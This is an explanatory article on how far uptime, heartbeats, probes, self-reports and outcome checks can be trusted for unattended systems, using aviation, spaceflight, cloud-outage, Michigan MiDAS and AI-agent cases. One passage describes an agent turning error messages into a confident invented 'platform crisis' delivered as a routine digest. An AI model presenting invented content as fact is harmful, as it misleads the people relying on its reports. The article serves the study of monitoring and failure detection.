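# Which health metrics can be trusted when an autonomous system runs without human supervision

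## What a metric can tell you about a system nobody is watching

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that work without a person directing each step. Spacecraft, driverless trains, the protective equipment on power grids, cloud services and the programs that decide benefit claims all run this way at least part of the time. The people responsible for them rarely see the work itself, so they rely on signals such as a count of hours since the last restart, a light on a control panel or a message that a job has finished. Someone has to judge from those signals whether the system is working, or let another program judge.

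AI agents have made unwatched systems more common. An agent here is a language model that calls software tools, reads and writes data, and works through a task in many steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that many organisations run agents without a person reviewing every task. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study. Some engineers want agents to do the monitoring too. Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea, proposes that agents respond first when software breaks and call a human only when they cannot fix the problem. Hochstein (2026), who discusses the proposal in *Wild AI-related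 reliability incidents are coming*, worries that these agents may be the most complex software anyone has ever built.

Automated indicators can look normal while a system is failing its user. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent that ran continuously on one Mac and exchanged messages with its owner over WhatsApp and Discord. After handling an alert, the agent saved some notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a filename reserved by the surrounding software. Any text in that file switched on a protocol under which the model replied with only an acknowledgement code if nothing needed attention. Another component stripped that code from outgoing messages. For 13 hours, the agent replied to every message but the user received nothing. Each component worked as designed, and the automated indicators stayed green.

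### The basic terms

An *operational metric*, or indicator, is a signal that a system routinely produces while running and that people or programs use as evidence of its condition. *Ground truth* is the actual state of the system and of what it acts on, whatever the indicators show. In Wu's case, the ground truth was that a user was looking at an empty chat.

A *false healthy reading* occurs when an indicator shows normal while the system is failing. This can happen even when the indicator works correctly. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* defines a silent failure as one in which an agent leaves a task incomplete without raising an exception, returning an error code or showing an unusual delay. A monitor that looks for those signs will miss it. *Gray Failure*, by Huang, Guo and colleagues, describes a similar problem that cloud engineers call gray failure,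 in which a fault affects applications but failure detectors may miss it.

The *silent period* is the time between the start of a failure and the moment someone or something that can act on it notices. One component in Wu's system ran for five days in a fallback mode that skipped its filtering. The log recorded the fallback, but nobody read that line, so all five days count as silent. In the 22 incidents Wu documented, the silent period lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and noticing a failure took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it. The true upper end is unknown because the list cannot include failures that are still silent.

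People judge unattended systems mostly on five kinds of evidence. *Liveness signals* show that a process is running or answering. They include uptime, heartbeats (short messages sent at regular intervals) and health endpoints (addresses that reply when another program queries them). A *status flag* is a stored or displayed value for a condition, such as "valve closed", "track vacant" or "success". A *self-report* is a system's own record of whether it finished its work. A *compliance label* is a certificate, seal or pass mark issued when somebody judged that a system met a stated rule. An *outcome check* tests the result itself, using something other than the part that produced it. For the mute assistant, a heartbeat would have shown a running process and a self-report would have listed answered messages, but a test message that had to arrive on an actual phone would have failed within minutes.

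### What changes when the person leaves

People who use a system or work near it detect many of its faults, though no design document mentions this role. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan et al., 2025) compared incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Part of that gap is probably because the AI services were newer, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview. But part of it comes from what the monitors measured. One monitor in the study raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls failed over an hour. A fluent wrong answer counts as a successful call, so it was often users who reported bad output.

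In Wu's system, a human reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures. In one such failure, a malformed character in scraped text made a nightly job send a broken request, and the resulting error messages were saved in a cache meant for the next step's research notes. The language model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models), which the system delivered as a routine digest. Every test passed. A reader who follows the industry could have doubted the story, but a test of whether the job had run and sent its digest would have passed.

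The evidence so far is discouraging for using an agent to read a system's metrics in place of a person. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports trials in which tool-using agents met several kinds of fault. Three kinds came with an error message, and agents detected them at rates within a point of one another even though they called for quite different repairs. A fourth kind came with no error message, and the detection rate was 32 points lower. The agents seem to react to the error text and do little to check the content against what it should be, so they help least where ordinary monitoring is already weakest. Human operators similarly accept wrong automated output when nothing in its presentation signals a problem.

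A human supervisor can also reject an implausible reading. In 2016 the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander was descending to Mars, too far away for anyone on Earth to intervene. A saturated sensor corrupted the computer's estimate of the craft's orientation, and when the computer combined that estimate with radar data, it calculated an altitude below ground level. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the lander then released its parachute early, fired its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and switched on the equipment meant for use after landing. It fell freely from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at an estimated 540 km/h. An engineer who saw a negative altitude during a parachute descent would suspect the instrument, but the software had no check to reject the reading.

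The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in a similar way in June 1996. Its active guidance unit had already reported its own failure and was transmitting a diagnostic pattern, which the flight computer misread as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket began to break up about 39 seconds into the flight.

Finally, when nobody checks a reading, automation acts on it directly. On 20 October 2025, health checks at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began to fail on machines that were working. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the cause to new servers that entered service before their network settings had reached them. The checks alternated between fail and pass, which repeatedly removed equipment from the address directory and put it back. This overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays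 triggered an automatic failover that took healthy capacity out of use. Some customers saw connection errors from 5:30 a.m. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and engineers resolved the errors at 9:36 by switching off the automatic failover. The automation acted on a false alarm in this case, but it would have acted on a false healthy reading in the same way.

The same outage had begun the night before, when a program relied on a check that was out of date. The program, which updates the addresses of AWS's DynamoDB database, checked only once, at the start of its run, that its plan was newer than the one in force. Unusual delays then held it up, and by the time it applied its plan, a newer one was in force. It overwrote the newer plan with its old one, a clean-up job deleted the old one, and every address for the service's regional endpoint disappeared. The automation could not repair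 the damage, so AWS engineers restored the addresses by hand.

### How much an "OK" is worth

An indicator is informative only if the rate at which it reads OK when the system is healthy differs from the rate when the system is faulty. A green light painted on a wall, for example, is uninformative because it always reads OK.

Medical statisticians use the same comparison for diagnostic tests and call the ratio of the two rates a likelihood ratio. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* explains that a ratio of 1 means the test is uninformative. For an OK reading, the ratio is the share of faulty hours with an OK reading divided by the share of healthy hours with one. The closer this ratio is to zero, the more an OK should reassure.

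Bayes' rule turns the two rates into the number an operator actually wants, the chance that the system is faulty given that the indicator reads OK:

$$P(\text{fault}\mid \text{OK})=\frac{P(\text{OK}\mid \text{fault})\,P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{OK}\mid \text{fault})\,P(\text{fault})+P(\text{OK}\mid \text{healthy})\,P(\text{healthy})}$$

Suppose a system is faulty 5% of the time, and its heartbeat reads OK in 99.9% of healthy hours and 80% of faulty ones. Over 100,000 hours, the heartbeat reads OK in 4,000 of the 5,000 faulty hours and 94,905 of the 95,000 healthy ones. The system is therefore faulty in 4,000 of the 98,905 hours that read OK, so seeing an OK lowers an operator's estimate of the chance of a fault from 5% to about 4.0%.

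An outcome check that misses 5% of faults and passes healthy hours as often as the heartbeat does would read OK in only 250 of the faulty hours. Using it instead of the heartbeat would lower the chance of a fault after an OK to about 0.26%.

| Indicator | Reads OK when healthy | Reads OK when faulty | Chance of a fault after an OK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted light | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Heartbeat | 99.9% | 80% | 4.0% |
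| Outcome check | 99.9% | 5% | 0.26% |

When the heartbeat stops, the chance of a fault rises from 5% to about 91%, because 1,000 of the 1,095 hours with a missed heartbeat are faulty. A missed heartbeat is a good alarm, but a continuing one is weak evidence that the system is healthy. Anyone who judges the metric only by its alarms will trust it too much when the heartbeat continues.

Overall accuracy hides the difference. The heartbeat agrees with the ground truth in 95.9% of hours, only slightly more than the painted light's 95%. When a system is healthy most of the time, nearly any indicator that usually reads OK will usually be right.

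How often the system is faulty to begin with also matters. If it were faulty 20% of the time, the chance of a fault would still be 1.2% after a passed outcome check and about 17% after an OK heartbeat. An indicator that is adequate for a mature service can therefore be too weak for a new one.

In practice, the 80% is hard to estimate. Operators have plenty of healthy hours to learn from, but to learn how an indicator behaves during failures, they need a separate record of when the system was failing. Undiscovered failures appear in the logs as healthy hours, so estimates that rely on those logs will tend to make the indicator look better than it is.

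### Why a hundred readings may be worth little more than one

Reading a weak indicator often could make up for its weakness if every reading were independent. Each OK would then multiply the odds of a fault by the same ratio, about 0.8 for the heartbeat, and a hundred OKs in a row would cut the chance of a fault from 5% to roughly one in 84 billion.

That figure isn't credible, because the readings can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a full disk stops a program from saving its results but the heartbeat process keeps running. The heartbeat reads OK now, and it will read OK in a minute for the same reason. If all hundred readings in a period are always the same, a hundred OKs occur in 80% of faulty periods, just as one OK does, and the chance of a fault stays at 4.0%.

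The assumption of conditional independence fails here. Under this assumption, once the true state is fixed, an error in one reading does not make an error in another more likely. According to *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, repeating even a weak test yields an accurate diagnosis, provided this assumption holds. In *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, Balayla (2022) derives the formula for repeated medical tests but warns that repeating the same test under similar conditions, close together in time, may not give a truly independent observation. Balayla advises following a positive result with a different test where one exists.

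Most real cases fall between full independence and complete dependence, and a formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure of where. If *k* readings have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent readings. As *k* grows, the result approaches $1/\bar\phi$ and stops there.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to a panel of nine language models from seven model families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate logically, and Kohli scored them on 1,000 items against the majority view of 100 human annotators per item. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best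 single member on 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would predict. Because the items include many on which people disagree, the exact figures are specific to this task, but the effective number of votes stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on three other datasets.

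With Kohli's correlation, a hundred heartbeats would provide about as much evidence as 2.5 independent ones. As a rough guide, they would lower the estimated chance of a fault from 5% to about 2.9%, which is still far higher than the chance after one passed outcome check.

Physical sensors can also fail from a shared cause. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan, France, on a test flight. It had three sensors measuring the angle at which the wing meets the air. Workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors, and water entered at least two of them and later froze, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. *Information Sheet I*, from the French accident investigator BEA, reports that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight and stayed in the same positions until the end. The crew, unaware of this, lost control during a low-speed check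 that relied on the aircraft's stall protection, and all seven people on board died. A third sensor protects against one failing alone, but if a single cause disables two, a majority vote can favour the faulty pair over the working sensor.

Ariane 5's backup guidance unit ran the same software as the active one, and ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that both failed simultaneously after 36 seconds of normal flight. An operator with access to the ground truth can check beforehand whether two indicators tend to miss the same faults, by comparing how often both miss a fault with how often they would if their errors were unrelated.

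## Deciding what counts as working, and checking it directly

An operator has to decide what counts as a failure before comparing an indicator with the ground truth. If the system will run unattended, the operator should decide this before it starts. Failure can occur at three levels: the service doesn't answer, its answers are wrong, or the people it affects are worse off because it ran.

An availability target measures whether a service responds, not whether its responses are correct. A common target is 99.9%, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Some operators count requests instead of minutes, so a service meets the target if 999,000 out of a million requests get a response with no error code. By either method, a service that answers every request wrongly scores 100%, while one that is always right but goes down for an hour a month scores about 99.86%.

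Written out for three systems, the levels might look like this:

| System | It answers | Its answers are correct | People are no worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging assistant | Every message gets a reply | The reply reaches the phone and is true | The owner does not act on invented news |
| Airliner's autopilot | The autopilot stays engaged | The aircraft holds its assigned route and altitude | Everyone on board can breathe |
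| Benefits program | Every claim gets a decision | The decision fits what the claimant actually earned | No honest claimant loses money |

The conditions get harder to measure from left to right. A program can count its own unanswered requests, but it has no record of a passenger short of oxygen or a family that lost its tax refund unless somebody adds a way to track such things. People can be tempted to measure only the conditions in the first column and assume that those in the other two are met.

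### A flight that followed its route

On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Larnaca in Cyprus for Prague via Athens, with 121 people on board. The Greek Air Accident Investigation & Aviation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006) concluded that the cabin pressurisation switch was set to manual and that the crew missed this in three sets of checks. Five minutes after take-off, as the aircraft climbed through 12,040 feet, a horn warned of low cabin pressure. The captain told the airline's base about a take-off configuration warning and a problem with equipment cooling. A ground engineer asked him to confirm that the pressurisation panel was on automatic, and the captain asked in reply where the cooling system's circuit breakers were. Radio contact ended about eight minutes after the horn.

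Lack of oxygen incapacitated the pilots. The autopilot levelled off at 34,000 feet and flew the programmed route to Athens.

Everything on the Athens controller's radar screen looked normal. The aircraft was at its assigned altitude and on its airway, it had entered Greek airspace at the estimated time, and its transponder showed no emergency code. Controllers in Cyprus had already called the flight several times without a reply and had told a planner in Athens by telephone. The planner and the radar controller later gave conflicting accounts of whether the planner had passed the message on. The radar controller first called the flight about 52 minutes after its last radio exchange, when it was due to descend.

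The investigators thought an earlier call would have changed little. A crew whose radio has failed is supposed to hold the last assigned altitude as far as a beacon near the destination and then descend. The autopilot was flying that same path, so the radar track fit an incapacitated crew and a healthy crew with a dead radio equally well until 07:21 UTC, when the aircraft passed the beacon and stayed at 34,000 feet. Fighter jets intercepted it an hour later. At 08:32, two hours and 19 minutes after the horn, one of their pilots reported an empty captain's seat and a person slumped over the first officer's controls. The engines ran out of fuel, and the aircraft hit a hillside at 09:03, killing everyone on board.

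The radar readings were accurate and the autopilot carried out its task, but neither gave any information about the air in the cabin. By the time the fighter pilot could see into the cockpit, nobody on the ground could help. That information was needed earlier, in the few minutes when the crew could still have put on their masks.

### A fraud program that found a great deal of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the program searched for discrepancies in claimants' records, automatically decided whether they had committed fraud, and collected the money, partly by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. According to Justia's summary of a later appeal, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), claimants got a fraud finding if they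 failed to return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers.

The agency also averaged wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a cleaner earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses the job, and honestly claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. The employer reports $6,500 for the quarter, which the agency averages to $500 a week over 13 weeks. The cleaner then appears to have undeclared earnings in all eight weeks of the claim.

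The number of fraud findings rises when a program catches more fraud and also when it accuses more honest people, so a rise alone doesn't show that the program is working. Metro Times reports that the agency saw an immediate jump in fraud claims and had established nearly 27,000 fraud cases by the year after the launch. The agency's director, who got an update on the project every week or two, recalled an occasional "hiccup" but testified that "it did what we thought it was to do," according to the district court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

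A state review found that 93% of the determinations the computer made alone were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported. According to Courthouse News, at least 20,000 people were wrongly accused. One woman interviewed in Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* received a letter demanding over $13,000, though she had been eligible for her benefits.

The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 more cases in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, of the first 14,454, staff upheld 7,582 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. The two groups together included roughly 50,000 cases and 40,000 people. These totals count everyone under review, not only those falsely accused.

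A reversal did not always establish innocence. Wage averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in the second group, and the agency reversed those cases unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, which employers often didn't do. Some people who had cheated probably had their findings overturned, but an agency that cannot show which weeks a person worked has no grounds for a fraud finding. The second group's lower reversal rate suggests that human involvement helped, though the cases that reached staff may have been different to begin with.

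The director switched off the automatic decisions in August 2015, about 22 months after the launch, because staff had warned that the system was finding fraud too often. Somebody had probably noticed earlier. An agency lawyer testified to having advised against the fraud decision rules, without effect, though it is unclear from the record which director received the advice. The collections unit spoke by phone with accused people, who were best placed to describe the harm, but its staff had no part in deciding cases. They told callers who questioned a decision to hang up and ring customer service.

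Outside findings came after the shutdown. The US Department of Labor formally found in November 2015 that the practice broke federal rules. Two state audits came out in February and April 2016, according to the Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) and Claimant Services* (2018). In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024).

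MiDAS produced answers, and they were correct in the sense that they followed the rules the agency had approved. An operator who defines working as "the answers are correct" therefore needs to state what the answers must agree with. If the standard is the program's own specification, a test can pass every false accusation that the specification produces.

### Sending a test case through the whole system

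A *synthetic end-to-end transaction* is an invented request that travels through the real system. The operator prepares an input with a known correct result. A scheduled program submits it through the same interface customers use, then waits for the result where a customer would receive it. If the result is wrong or late, the program raises an alarm. Afterwards, it removes the test records to keep them out of real accounts and statistics.

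The invented cleaner would have made a good test case for MiDAS. The right answer is "no fraud", so a different answer in the first week would have exposed the problem with averaging.

With a synthetic transaction, the right answer is easy to know because the operator chose the input. Most of the work is in building the test and keeping it harmless, which takes care when the system sends payments or demands for money. Some actions, such as landing on Mars, can't be rehearsed in the live system at all. A synthetic transaction also tests only the route it takes, and real failures often depend on conditions that nobody thought to include.

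*Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) examined how often software failed to do what its users were promised while it kept running and showed no clear error. The study covered nine widely used programs that run across many machines, including databases, file systems and a search engine. The researchers sampled 1,922 of 38,786 bug reports and found 747 that described potential failures in real use. Silent violations made up 39% of those on average, ranging from 20% to 57% between systems. The researchers analysed 109 of the silent violations in depth.

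Programs can use a service called ZooKeeper to keep track of one another. A program can leave a temporary entry there, which ZooKeeper guarantees to delete once the program disconnects. In one failure, ZooKeeper stayed up but didn't delete the entry of a program that had crashed, so other programs kept trying to connect to the crashed program.

More than half of the 109 failures occurred only after a specific kind of request. Another condition, particular timing, was necessary for 39%, and 41% appeared only when several types of condition coincided. Routine maintenance, such as upgrading the system or removing a machine, triggered 23%. A test that sends the same simple request every minute would miss many of these failures. It would also miss failures that develop later. In 40% of cases, the system behaved as promised at first but stopped doing so afterwards. A test that saves a file and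 immediately reads it back should therefore read it again the next day and after maintenance.

Ordinary testing before release had not prevented these failures. In 73% of cases, the developers already had a test for the promised behavior that failed, but they ran it under the wrong conditions. Users found the problems mostly by luck. In all 34 cases where they explained how, they had noticed something odd elsewhere, such as a strange file, an unexpected log entry or an error in an unrelated request. The 39% figure is probably too low, because a bug report exists only if someone noticed the problem.

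### Conditions that must always hold

An *invariant* is a condition that should be true whatever the system is doing. For example, the money leaving one account must equal the money arriving in others. The operator writes the condition in a form a program can evaluate, records the relevant events as the system runs, and tests the condition continuously. If a test fails, waiting briefly and testing again before raising an alarm avoids false alarms from unfinished work.

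Invariants suit systems where nobody knows the right answer in advance, because they require only a property that every right answer shares. Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, applies them to AI agents that write and run their own data-processing code. A typical silent fault in such code is a filter that discards 95% of a table's rows without raising an error. A monitor with fixed rules checks for sudden changes in the number of rows or the share of empty values, and it can pause or abort the work. The monitor takes little compute because it makes no calls to a language model. However, it cannot detect a table that is plausible but wrong, and Khurana says that the system does not guarantee correctness without ground truth.

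A fraud finding requires that the agency overpaid somebody. In 5% of the MiDAS reversals that the Michigan agency analysed, or roughly 340 findings, it had not. A single line of code that enforced this invariant could have blocked those findings, but it would have let through the other 95% of the findings that were later reversed.

The main cost is writing the conditions. Complex software makes thousands of promises, and most exist only as prose in a manual. Lou and colleagues built a tool called Oathkeeper to extract them from tests that developers had written after earlier failures. It works in several steps:

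1. It runs each old test twice, on the repaired software and on the faulty version, and records the events in order.
2. It fits 18 rule templates to the repaired run. One template is "every A must be followed by a B".
3. It keeps the rules that hold in the repaired run and fail in the faulty one.
4. It discards any rule that the software's other tests contradict.
5. It checks the remaining rules every second on the live system.

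Suppose the repaired run is A, B, C, A, B and the faulty run stops at A, B, C, A. The rule "every A must be followed by a B" is kept because the last A in the faulty run has no B after it.

Oathkeeper derived 1,644 rules from 26 old failures in three systems. The team then reproduced seven failures that had appeared 9 to 34 months later with different causes, and the rules caught six, on average within a second. Checking the rules reduced the systems' throughput by 1.27%. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the seven failures because they violated guarantees related to the old failures, so six out of seven is not an estimate of how often the rules would catch failures in general. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures in Production* (2025) describes a related approach that turns the test code itself into live checks, which caught 15 of 20 reproduced failures.

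The rules can also raise false alarms. When the team ran ordinary workloads, between 4% and 12% of the rules that were activated were false, depending on the system. For the file system HDFS, that is about 70 bad rules, each of which could wake somebody at night. Many other rules were never activated. On ZooKeeper, the workload activated only 11% of them, and a rule that has not been activated provides no evidence that the system is healthy.

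Training an AI model is a harder case, because nobody knows beforehand what the finished weights (the numbers that training adjusts) should be. A run with a bug in it can finish normally and yield a somewhat worse model. Even so, weights meant to be trained should change after an update, frozen weights should not, and synchronised copies of a model on different machines should match. TrainCheck (Jiang et al., 2025, cited in *torchtest2*, 2026) automates checks for silent errors, so engineers need not wait for a disappointing final score. A model can meet all these conditions and still learn the wrong thing from bad data.

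### Comparing the records with the world

*Reconciliation* compares what a system has on record with what exists. For example, an operator can compare the system's list of stored files with a second list made by inspecting the disks. This reveals both missing files and files the system has no record of. A person or program then has to investigate each mismatch. Evaluators of AI agents use the same idea when they inspect a database after an agent reports success.

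HDFS stores several copies of each data block and is supposed to spread them over more than one rack of machines, so that one power failure cannot destroy them all. Lou and colleagues describe a case in which HDFS placed the copies correctly, some machines failed, and the replacement copies all ended up on one rack. Files would still have been readable, so only comparing the copies' actual locations with the placement rule would have revealed the risk before a rack failed.

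Storage engineers check data with *checksums*, short numbers that a program computes from the data and stores beside it. Recomputing a checksum later shows whether the data has changed. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) summarises a 41-month study of 1.53 million disk drives by the storage company NetApp, which found more than 400,000 checksum mismatches. The disk controllers missed about 30,000 of these, which were found only during scrubbing, a background process that reads stored data just to check it. Without scrubbing, a fault in a file that nobody opens can go undetected for years.

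Scrubbing also shows that reconciliation can take a lot of work, because it requires reading all the stored data. Comparing records across machines is even harder because the records change during the comparison. Lou and colleagues found that 74% of the violations they studied were detectable within a single component, so an operator can start with local comparisons, which take less work, and add global ones later.

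The right answer can be unclear because a mismatch does not show which side is wrong, or because the promised behavior has no deadline. For example, ZooKeeper is only supposed to delete certain empty entries "eventually," so finding one may just mean that the operator checked too early. The operator has to choose a time limit and accept that the check will sometimes raise false alarms or miss real failures.

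Reconciliation misses any error that is the same in the records and in the world. Michigan could have matched every dollar it collected to a debt in its files, and every debt would still have rested on a bad decision. Likewise, if a program computes a checksum from a wrong number, the check will keep passing as long as the number stays the same.

### Doing the work twice

*Independent recomputation* checks directly for wrong numbers. The operator recalculates some or all of the results by a separate method and compares them with the originals. This can double the work. Checking only a random sample takes less work but can miss rare errors.

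Even the processor running a program can produce a wrong number. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines silent data corruption as a hardware-induced failure that produces an incorrect result without any log entry, exception or error report. Engineers at Google and Meta drew attention to the problem in 2021, and it has persisted. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues at Google (2025) write that defective computing chips of every type used in data centres get through factory testing at least ten times as often as industry targets allow. They call for better ways to find defective chips already in service, and for faster diagnosis that starts from the incorrect behaviour of a whole system.

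*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* reports that Meta found silent corruption on about one machine in 1,000. That sounds rare, but large jobs use many machines. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors, or 2,048 machines if each holds eight. If every machine had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being defective, the chance of at least one bad machine in the job would be

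$$1-0.999^{2048}\approx 87\%$$

The Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and engineers knew about each one because the job stopped. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* also gives an expected rate of one silent corruption every week or two in large training runs. At that rate, a 54-day run would have four to eight corruptions that didn't stop the job.

Repeating every calculation would catch many of these errors but would use a great deal of computing power. For some calculations there is a cheaper check. Multiplying two tables of numbers, or matrices, is the main arithmetic of AI training. If *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, and $\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ is a row of ones, then

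$$\mathbf{1}^{\top}C=(\mathbf{1}^{\top}A)\,B$$

In words, the column totals of the answer must equal the column totals of *A* multiplied by *B*. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of *C* add up to 62 and 72. The columns of *A* add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying the row (4, 6) by *B* also gives 62 and 72. If a faulty processor had produced 51 instead of 50, the second total would have been 73, and the mismatch would have exposed the error. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, computing *C* by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, and the check takes a million.

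Two errors in the same column can cancel out, and the check doesn't detect errors that were already in *A* or *B*. Computers also round their results, so the check has to tolerate small differences and will miss errors of that size.

Recomputing a result can give a second wrong answer. A damaged circuit may make the same error every time, so repeating the calculation on it can fail in the same way that Ariane 5's backup did. The second calculation has to differ from the first in whatever might be wrong, which is hard to arrange when nobody yet knows what that is.

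Michigan's review recomputed the cases by hand. According to the agency's list of reasons, 72% of the reversals came from wage averaging. Those required a different method, because running the same averaging on another computer would have reproduced the same accusations. Another 22.5% required different information. In 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5%, it considered documents that had arrived after the original decision.

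## Judging signs of life: uptime, heartbeats and health checks

Checking results directly takes effort, so many operators start with liveness signals, which most systems produce from the day they are installed. Operators can use these signals without knowing what the correct output should be. But one part of a system can keep producing a signal after another part has stopped doing useful work.

*Uptime* is the simplest of these signals. The operating system records when a program started and subtracts that from the current time. Uptime keeps growing even if the program does nothing, so a program that froze on Monday has a longer uptime on Friday than a healthy one that an engineer restarted on Wednesday. A low uptime is more informative, because if nobody restarted the program, it probably crashed.

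A program must send each *heartbeat* message itself. If a second program receives none within a set time, called the *timeout*, it treats the first as failed.

### How long to wait

A missing heartbeat can mean that the sender has crashed, or only that the sender or the network is slow. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) defines two properties for judging a failure detector. *Completeness* means that the detector eventually suspects every process that has crashed. *Accuracy* limits how often it suspects processes that haven't crashed, and the strictest version allows no false suspicions.

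A detector can easily be complete by suspecting every process, or accurate by suspecting none, but neither approach provides any information. Guaranteeing both properties is impossible if messages can take arbitrarily long, because no waiting time rules out a slow message. Chandra and Toueg describe a practical compromise in which the detector clears its suspicion of a process when a heartbeat arrives from it, and lengthens that process's timeout. This makes false alarms rarer, but real crashes take longer to detect.

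Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, worked out how to calculate this trade-off. In their example, an operator wants to detect a crash within 30 seconds and to have at most one false alarm a month on average. The network loses 1% of messages and delivers the rest in 0.02 seconds on average. A heartbeat every 9.97 seconds is enough. If the operator keeps that rate but changes the deadline, their formula gives these results:

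| Deadline for detecting a crash | Heartbeats that must go missing to cause a false alarm | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1 | 17 minutes |
| 25 seconds | 2 | 28 hours |
| 35 seconds | 3 | 117 days |

Each ten seconds added to the timeout makes false alarms about 100 times rarer, because one more message has to go missing before the alarm goes off, and the network loses one message in 100. This assumes that the network loses each message independently. A cable fault that blocks all messages for a minute would cause a false alarm at any of these settings.

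Chandra and Toueg's definitions cover only crashes, in which a process stops for good. A detector can be complete and accurate in their sense and still miss every process that is stuck or giving wrong answers.

### A heartbeat from the wrong part

A *watchdog timer* is a circuit that restarts a computer unless software resets its countdown in time. *The Linux Watchdog driver API* (Weingel, 2002) describes the usual arrangement on Linux, in which a small background program notifies the watchdog at regular intervals. If the whole system freezes, the notifications stop and the watchdog restarts the machine. One sample loop just sends a notification, sleeps for 10 seconds and repeats.

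That loop doesn't test any other program. Suppose the computer controls a pump, and the control program is waiting for a reply that will never come. The loop keeps running, so the watchdog never restarts the computer.

Small devices can have the same defect when a programmer resets the watchdog from a timer interrupt, a clock signal that makes the processor pause its work, run a short routine and resume. The routine runs on schedule whatever the main program is doing, which makes it a convenient place for the reset but also means that the reset provides no evidence about the main program. If the main program is caught in an endless loop, the interrupt still resets the watchdog and then returns the processor to the loop. The watchdog detects only failures that also stop the interrupt.

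Huang and colleagues describe the equivalent in server software. The module that handles requests is stuck, but a separate heartbeat module keeps running. Recovery software that relies on the heartbeat treats the server as healthy, even though its clients get no service.

Weingel suggests a better arrangement, in which the software notifies the watchdog only after confirming that a web server still responds. The notification then depends on at least one thing users need.

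### What container platforms check

Much cloud software runs in *containers*, packages that hold a program and the files it needs. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, can check them with three kinds of probe, according to its *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*. A *startup probe* checks whether the program has finished starting, and the other probes wait until it passes. A *liveness probe* then runs at intervals, and Kubernetes restarts the container after repeated failures. A *readiness probe* controls whether the container receives traffic, and failing it doesn't cause a restart.

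By default, Kubernetes sends a probe every 10 seconds, waits one second for a response and acts after three failures in a row. A program that freezes therefore stays in place for roughly 20 to 30 seconds.

Kubernetes health checks, called probes, are easy to pass. A program passes a web probe if it returns any response code from 200 to 399, whatever the content, or if it redirects the probe to a different host. It passes a connection probe if it accepts the connection, even if it closes it immediately. If the operator hasn't set up a probe, Kubernetes treats the program as having passed.

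The example probes in Kubernetes' *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes* don't test any real work. One passes as long as a certain file exists. Another calls a routine that returns "ok" for the first 10 seconds after the program starts and an error after that. They are demonstrations designed to fail on schedule, but a team that copied them for a real service would only be checking whether a file exists or how long the program has been running.

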